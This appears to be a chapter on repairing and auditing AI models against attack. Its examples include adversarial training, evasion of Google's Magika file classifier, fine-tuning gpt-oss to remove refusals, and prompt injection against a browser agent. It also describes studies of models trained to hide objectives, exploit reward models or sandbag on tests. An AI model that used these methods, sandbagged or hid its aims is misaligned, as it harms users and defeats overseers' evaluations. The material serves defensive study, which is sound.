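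Backdoors that enter only through training data are easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and access to the weights doesn't provide them.

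Developers who train their own models mostly need to worry about undetectable backdoors if they can't trust their staff or tools. These backdoors matter more to a developer who downloads a model from a hub or pays someone else to train one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists. A little further training may not help either, since they show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input works if the noise is large enough compared with the change that triggers the backdoor, but a trainer who expects the noise can build a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

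## Repairing the model and testing it again

When a white-box attack succeeds, the tester can give the developer an input that the model gets wrong, and often some idea of the cause. The right repair depends on that cause. If a product classifier relies on a watermark that appeared in many of its training photographs, the developer can remove the watermarks and retrain the classifier. If the fault is in the code that shrinks each photograph, the developer can correct the code without retraining the model. But an attack often works on most inputs without revealing a single cause, and then the developer has to change how the model learns.

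Before repairing the model, the developer should try the attack on more inputs and on the complete product. A failure on one photograph may come from a wrong label in the training data, but failures on half of the photographs almost certainly don't. The developer should also divide the failures into two groups, using one to repair the model and the other to test the repair. A model can get an input right because it trained on that input, so testing on the first group can't show whether the repair works on anything else.

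### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

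Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is the white-box attack, for which a developer can use PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs. Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Attack each one, using the model's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, keeping the correct labels.
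4. Throw the altered examples away and start again with the next batch.

The two-pixel classifier can show a single step. Its cat image is (0.6, 0.3) and the budget is 0.1 per pixel. The attack produces (0.5, 0.4), to which the model gives a 45% probability of "cat". To lower the loss, training raises each cat weight and lowers the matching dog weight by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the training step), $p$ is the probability of the right class and $x_i$ is the brightness of the pixel. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weights for the first pixel change by 0.14 and those for the second by 0.11. The new scores are

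$$z_{\text{cat}} = 3.14x_1 + 1.11x_2 \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = 0.86x_1 + 3.89x_2$$

An ordinary training step would apply the same rule to the unaltered image. The table compares the two steps using the cat logit minus the dog logit, so a positive number means the model favors "cat".

| | Original image | Worst change within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| After one ordinary step | +0.49 | −0.02 |
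| After one adversarial step | +0.53 | +0.03 |

Both steps make the model more confident about the original, but only the adversarial step protects it from the attack. Because this model is linear, the gradient-sign attack finds the most damaging change within the budget. That attack now fails, so no change within the budget can make the model classify this cat as a dog.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

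The same step also makes a correct answer wrong. Suppose the training data include a dog at (0.4, 0.3). The original classifier got it right, with a gap of −0.10, but after the adversarial step the gap is +0.08 and the answer is "cat". The ordinary step causes the same mistake, which further ordinary training on both images could correct. Adversarial training is harder because the point (0.5, 0.4) lies within the budget of both images, so any answer the model gives there is wrong for one of them. With many examples like these, adversarial training may make the model less accurate on some unaltered images in order to resist attacks on others.

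Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on unaltered photographs. In the PubDef tests, the best adversarially trained ImageNet model was about 17 percentage points less accurate on them than an undefended model.

Adversarial training also takes much more computing. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and backwards once for each example. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten runs in each direction, so the training step takes about 11 times as much computing. A one-step attack would only double the computing, but the model may learn to resist that single step while PGD still fools it. Attacks on text and bytes take more computing because they try many replacements. Ten steps of greedy coordinate gradient, with 512 candidates per step, would add 5,120 forward runs per example.

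### Why a list of old attacks isn't enough

A developer could avoid most of this computation by generating the attacks once and adding them to the training data. This can fail, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Suppose the developer saves the attacked cat (0.5, 0.4), labels it "cat", and trains a new model on it, the original cat, and the dog. Training might produce a model whose logit gap is $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$.

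| Image | Logit gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original cat (0.6, 0.3) | +0.1 | Cat |
| Saved attack (0.5, 0.4) | +0.2 | Cat |
| Dog (0.4, 0.3) | −0.3 | Dog |
| New attack on the cat (0.5, 0.2) | −0.4 | Dog |

The model gets all its training examples right and is even more confident about the saved attack than about the original. But the second pixel was brighter in the saved attack, so the model now treats a bright second pixel as evidence of a cat. The repair has moved the weakness from one direction to the other, and an attacker who computes the gradient again will darken that pixel and succeed.

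If the developer recomputes attacks during training, (0.5, 0.2) becomes one of the next training examples, and the model can no longer lower its loss with that shortcut. Recomputing doesn't guarantee robustness, because the model trains only on changes that the inner attack finds and the budget allows. It may still fail against a better search or a larger change.

### Gmail's file classifier

Google had to repair Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, when its weights were already public. Gmail scans attachments for known malware, then uses Magika and some simpler tools to choose a specialised scanner for each file. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another file type can get it sent to the wrong scanner, which is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

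Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, suspected that Gmail ran the public version of Magika. With Google's permission, they sent test files through Gmail and saw the same behaviour as in the public version. The deployed model did have the same weights, so anyone could download them and mount a white-box attack on one component of a closed product.

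Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient to choose which bytes to change. They tested 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and changing five bytes was enough to fool it on 90% of them. Many of those files would no longer have opened, so the researchers then attacked seven common formats, changing only bytes that don't affect how a file works. With that restriction, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success in every format. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

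These percentages cover only Magika's mistakes, and a misrouted file still has to get past Gmail's other checks. The researchers got one malicious PDF through the whole system to a second account of their own, but only after making further changes to avoid checks that don't depend on Magika.

### Five repairs that fell short

Gmail could have run a private model instead. To test this option, the researchers trained a new copy of Magika from a different random starting point and attacked it using one surrogate model. Changing ten bytes fooled the new copy 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the deployed weights. But an attacker who trained many surrogates and attacked them all together did almost as well as one with the deployed weights.

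They then gave the private model a different architecture. This also weakened attacks computed on a single surrogate, but attacks computed on a varied group of surrogates worked better.

The third repair changed which bytes the private model read and kept their positions secret. An attacker could guess positions at random, train surrogates for each guess and attack all the surrogates together. With groups of up to 4,096 surrogates, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could reach the same success rate with less computing by first sending specially prepared files to Gmail and using the responses to narrow down the positions.

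Another method trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This lowers $\cos\theta$, the share of the damage that carries over in the formula for transfer attacks. The method worked against an attacker who had only the public model, but attackers who used it to train several surrogates of their own regained much of the effectiveness they had lost.

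The researchers also tried a version of adversarial training. For every training batch, they computed new attacks against the public Magika and trained the private model to classify the altered files. This differs slightly from the min–max problem because the private model never trains on attacks against its own latest weights. The private model became better at resisting small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than it had seen in training succeeded almost every time.

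Adversarial training also made the private model less accurate on ordinary files. Without it, the model identified 99% of them correctly. Training against ten-byte attacks reduced that to 97%, and training against fifteen-byte attacks reduced it to below 90%. On a million files, those rates mean 10,000, 30,000 and over 100,000 errors. The researchers dropped the method because of this loss of accuracy and because attackers could train their surrogates in the same way.

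### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

The repair Google deployed changes the input before it reaches the model. It uses ideas from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in several rounds with a secret key.

1. Gmail takes the 1,536 bytes that Magika would normally read and divides them into 96 blocks of 16.
2. It scrambles each block with one round of AES and a secret key.
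3. A model that Google trained on files scrambled with the same key identifies the file type.

In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the result, and their new values depend on the key. An attacker's surrogate model uses a different key, so a change that fools the surrogate produces a different pattern in the input to Gmail's model.

The model can still learn from scrambled files because the same block always produces the same result. If files of one type usually begin with the same 16 bytes, their scrambled versions will usually begin with the same 16 bytes as each other too. The researchers suspect the method works here because file types differ so clearly, and they aren't sure it would suit harder tasks. More rounds of AES reduced accuracy significantly, as did a mode in which each block also affects the next. One round adds less than a microsecond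 per file.

To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Such changes, when made to 50 bytes, fooled the defended model 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes by the model, since changing many bytes at random can also fool it.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
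| The deployed weights; the file need not work | 5 | 90% |
| The deployed weights; the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate for a private, undefended model | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates for the defended model, but not its weights or key | 50 | 20% |

The drop from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes therefore reflects both the scrambling Google added and the attacker's loss of white-box access. The third row suggests that keeping the model private would by itself account for much of the improvement against an attacker with one surrogate. The scrambling matters more against an attacker with hundreds, since such attackers had overcome most of the other repairs.

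Adversarial examples for the new model still exist, but they are harder to find. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who had the weights and key, or who sent Gmail enough queries, could still succeed. The researchers wanted only to make Magika strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system.

The key is also harder to replace than an ordinary password, because the model is trained on files scrambled with that particular key. If it leaks, Google has to retrain the model with a new one. One round of AES is much weaker than the ten or more that the full cipher uses, so the full cipher's long record of resisting attack doesn't apply here. The test with 512 surrogates is good evidence about attackers who guess keys, but weak evidence about those who try to work out the real key from Gmail's responses.

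### Testing gpt-oss before releasing its weights

Google could repair Gmail by replacing the public model with a private one. A developer who publishes a model's weights does not have this option, because people will keep their copies. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one.

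Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, useful training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, in two stages. First, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in two areas, using a web browser for biology and practice hacking contests for cybersecurity.

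Testing only the release version would have been misleading. On one set of biology questions, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. But the fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and fine-tuning barely helped. None of the models could break into OpenAI's simulated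 networks without hints.

The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came near it. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those models or given them all the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

OpenAI's estimate of the worst case could also be too low. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small training set and simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also used 2025 methods, and future attackers will be able to apply better ones to the same weights.

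According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The test informed that decision but did not repair the model. OpenAI released the original and kept the fine-tuned copies private, and anyone with the weights can still train the original to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can become serious even though each increase looks small.

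### Can a developer repair an open-weight model?

Training a model to refuse is a poor repair if attackers can fine-tune the model. Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this is up to ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities.

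OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It hadn't halved the biology data for o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities. When OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals and compared the two models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data had therefore made little difference, but removing all of the most dangerous material might still help.

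Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that a search tool supplies, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer who filters should therefore repeat the fine-tuning test with search tools switched on.

### Similar tests in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested both on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The fine-tuned models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

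The account describes removing refusals but not OpenAI's second stage, which trained the model to be more skilled in each field. It is therefore better evidence of what Inkling already knew than of what a well-funded attacker could teach it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also reports that the released model sometimes complied with harmful requests when users phrased them indirectly or as role-play. It advises customers to add their own filters, which leaves part of the repair to them.

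Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, write that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release. They also describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people could use it through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until a developer publishes the weights, it controls every copy of the model and can still repair it.

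Few developers test their models this thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none. There is also no agreed way to do the test well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

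### Repairing a browser agent again and again

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep repairing it after release. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, includes an agent that reads pages and can click and type for the user. Prompt injections in those pages can make the agent act against the user's wishes.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections before criminals do. ITPro reports that OpenAI uses these attacks for adversarial training, concentrating on those that currently defeat the agent. It then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker. This is close to the min–max method, with a trained attacker in place of PGD, and it avoids the main weakness of a fixed list of attacks. According to TechInformed,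 the attacker found a new class of prompt injections, and OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and tighter safeguards around it.

To judge that repair, a reader would need to know how often a strong attacker succeeded against the agent before the update, and how often an equally strong, newly trained attacker succeeds against it afterward. Retesting with the old attacker would make the repair look more effective than it is, because the new agent was trained specifically to resist that attacker.

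Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google's security team takes a similar view of Gemini in its office products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

### Testing the repaired model

After repairing a model, the developer should run the new attack first, because if it succeeds, the developer has to change the model again and any other results will be out of date. The developer should then test ordinary accuracy, and finally run the test of the whole system, which is usually the slowest.

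The tester can begin with the failures that the developer kept out of the repair. If the model still fails on them, the repair hasn't worked. Otherwise, the tester still has to design a new adaptive attack with full knowledge of the repair and compute it on the new weights. The two-pixel model that trained on a saved attack would pass the test on the held-out failures but fail against the new attack.

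If the repair depends on a secret, the tester should attack the model both with and without access to the secret. For a model like Gmail's, that means one test with surrogate models, another with queries to the real system, and a third with the weights and key.

To check ordinary accuracy, the developer should run the old and new models on the same unaltered inputs and compare the results for each class, because a small average drop can hide a large drop in one class. For a language model, the test should include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would resist most attacks but be useless.

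The test also needs enough inputs. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, a test of 1,000 inputs will show about ten extra errors, which could easily be due to chance. Testing several thousand inputs would make it easier to tell whether accuracy really fell.

Lower accuracy can also be a security problem. When the researchers trained Magika against fifteen-byte attacks, it misidentified more than one ordinary file in ten. Any malware among those files could have gone to the wrong scanner even if nobody had tried to fool the model.

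**The whole system.** An attacker will use whichever route works best, so a large improvement in one component may produce a smaller improvement in the product. Suppose an email service has three weaknesses, with these invented success rates:

| Route | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the file classifier | 90% | 20% |
| Hide the malware in a format that no scanner can open | 40% | 40% |
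| Fool the right scanner | 15% | 15% |
| Best route for the attacker | 90% | 40% |

The developers could accurately report that they had cut the success rate of attacks on the classifier by 70 percentage points, but for an attacker who switches to another route, the rate falls by only 50 points. The next repair should deal with the unreadable formats, because further work on the classifier would no longer lower the attacker's best success rate.

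Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a system after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the tools the model can use or the way it is released. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a customer who adapts a repaired model has to test it too. If the developer published the old weights, the repair protects only those who install the new version.

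## What outside testers find at each level of access

A customer or regulator judging a developer's claim of robustness usually relies on a report of someone else's test. The developer's own testers have the model's weights, but their employer wants a good result. Outside testers are more independent, but they see only what the developer shows them. To decide how far to trust their findings, a reader needs some idea of what they would have found with more access.

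### Four arguments for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their case combines four claims that need different evidence.

- Stronger attacks: a tester with the weights can compute gradients instead of estimating them from queries. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well on language models. They add that gradient searches find different failures, often strings of gibberish that no person would think to try.
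- Diagnosis: queries can show that a model fails, but rarely why. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. With the activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can work out the user's politics from them. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers.
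- Fine-tuning: a little extra training can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove.
- Separate components: a tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stepped in.

Suppose two products each stop 99% of attacks. In the first, the model refuses 90% of them and a filter catches 90% of the rest. In the second, the model refuses none and the filter catches 99%. The two products look the same from outside, but an attacker who gets past the filter succeeds 10% of the time against the first and every time against the second.

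Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

### The case for queries as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that the auditor can then observe what the system does, so nobody can dispute that the evidence is about that system. Other evidence is less direct. Biased training data, for instance, doesn't prove that the finished model is biased.

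Black-box audits also have practical advantages. The auditor doesn't need to know how the system works, so the same test still applies after the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a different kind. The developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Black-box audits cost less than other audits, so the auditor can repeat them often. The auditor can also run them before release to test situations that haven't yet come up.

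Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test whose starting assumption is a legal presumption. Suppose a developer claims that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. If the law presumes the claim is true, the auditor has to disprove it. Twelve successes in 500 attempts would be enough, because a true rate of 1% would produce at least that many only about 0.5% of the time. If the law presumes the claim is false, the developer has to prove that the rate is below 1%. At the usual 5% threshold, that takes 299 attempts with no successes, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$.

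This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what the system will face. That is reasonable for a question about average behaviour, such as whether a hiring tool favours one group of applicants, but not for attackers, who keep searching until something works. Nasr and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini resisted a standard attack text but not a search, so a model could pass the 299-attempt test with standard texts and still be vulnerable to a search.

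Cen and Alur admit that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and they recommend adding other access where the question requires it. But they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an auditor who checks many systems can't design a new procedure for each one. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues about how often an auditor needs more than queries.

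### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Auditors want to know how a model will respond to prompts that attackers haven't invented yet. Fine-tuning tests by Che and colleagues gave a cautious estimate of the damage such prompts could do.

The researchers also tried to predict how well the best prompt attack would work on each model. Predictions based on other prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. When the researchers could also use attacks on weights and activations, with the same number of predictors, the correlation rose to 0.83. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%.

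That gain is useful but modest, and the sample is effectively smaller than 65 models, because 64 of them were snapshots from eight training methods, eight for each. Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests because the models aren't independent. In a second experiment, on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. There was no clear correlation between the two, but nine models would be too few to establish one.

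### Searching for hidden behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about this objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, the only team with neither the weights nor the training data, did not. This fits the argument for white-box audits, but with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

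In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using an AI agent instead of people. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

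With only ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text without the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same technique gave no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of runs.

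The white-box tools read the target's activations or altered them. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
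| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The worst tool was meant to make the target more honest by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. It cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. Other tools gave good clues that the agent failed to use. When the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

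White-box tools sometimes helped a great deal. Some targets were quietly sceptical of laws regulating AI. On one of them, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Even there, a black-box tool did slightly better, with 15 successes.

These results weaken the claim about diagnosis, at least for current tools used by an agent like this one. They don't affect the claims about stronger attacks or fine-tuning, because none of the white-box tools searched for inputs with gradients or trained the target further. The main results also come from one base model and a fairly small investigator. The best "black-box" tools need an interface that lets the tester drop the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, which ordinary chat products don't offer.

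### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested the value of fine-tuning more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). They gave a small team five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, a behavior called sandbagging, and the other three did not.

| Phase | What the team could use | Time limit | Models judged correctly |
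|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts, prompts and readings of activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning as well | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, so it got one of five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Fine-tuning then exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed. The extra hours may also have helped, since the team worked on the same models in both phases. One team testing five models can't give a reliable success rate.

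The experiment better supports fine-tuning as a way to measure ability. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is can still use the higher score.

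### Flaws outside the model

Some serious weaknesses are in the software around a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and CAISI later attacked the released version.

The team found two new vulnerabilities in conventional software but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

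A tester with the weights but not the rest of the product could not have found this chain. An auditor therefore needs to test the components separately to learn which of them provides the protection, and together to learn whether an attacker can combine their weaknesses.

### The risks of giving access

Each outsider with access adds another way for a model or its secrets to leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a tester could misuse a version of the model that never refuses, or leak ways around its safety filters. They also note that someone who works for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that the developer has to find staff to supervise the work.

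Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which sets out seven categories of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. The paper rates the severity of each risk for six types of access. These ratings reflect expert judgement, so they don't show how often such incidents happen. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

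Testing can also cause incidents without any theft. In August 2026, OpenAI described two incidents during outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards to make the test realistic. In the other, a configuration mistake at the security company Irregular let models reach the public internet from a test that should have been isolated.

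### Giving access without giving away the weights

Casper and colleagues propose that developers keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run white-box tools through a remote interface.

The developer still has to control what the interface returns. Suppose one layer multiplies its list of inputs $a$ by a table of weights $W$, and the interface reports both $a$ and the result $Wa$. If the layer has $h$ inputs, an auditor who collects $h$ independent examples can put the inputs side by side in a table $A$ and the results in a table $Y$, and then calculate

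$$W = YA^{-1}$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 examples would reveal every weight. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request. They regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an unsolved problem. The developer can also give auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real system.

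Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors who do similar on-site work. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, like those that bind financial auditors, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues note that competitors regularly try to hire a company's employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

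### What testers get in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the most detailed official description of the access outside testers should receive. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary says that companies that sign must have independent outsiders assess these models, unless a model is comparable to one already known to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

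The code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean accepted best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these correspond roughly to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, so on their reading a company could sometimes comply by allowing only queries. They also report that outside testers often get only days for work that needs weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

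OpenAI went further on November 16, 2026, when it signed agreements with four organisations that will place assessors inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The terms vary, as Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

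| Organisation | Task | Access or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Outputs from saved versions of the model, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
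| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of the models' internals; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only Goodfire's task is clearly white-box. The others may depend at least as much on access to documents and records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. All four projects mainly concern the models' own behaviour, so a customer who wants to know how often an outside attacker would succeed will still need other tests.

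Critics object that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that they can talk freely only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones reports that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

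The terms also affect what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

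### What a robustness report must disclose

Some testers already publish the conditions they worked under. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it listed the versions and reasoning records it had received. It also stated that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies involved removed nothing important to its conclusions.

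A reader needs the following before a number such as "2% attack success" means anything:

- The system: which version the testers attacked, which filters were switched on, and what the developer has changed since.
- The threat model: what counted as success, what the attacker could change and by how much.
- The access: whether the testers had outputs, scores, gradients or permission to fine-tune, and what they asked for but didn't get.
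- The effort: the attacks they used, whether they designed any for this particular defence, and the queries, computing and working time they spent.
- The count: how many inputs they tried, how many attempts they made on each, and how they checked the successes.
- Evidence that the attack works: its results on an undefended model, or with an unlimited perturbation budget.
- Independence: who paid, who chose the testers, and who could edit or withhold the findings.
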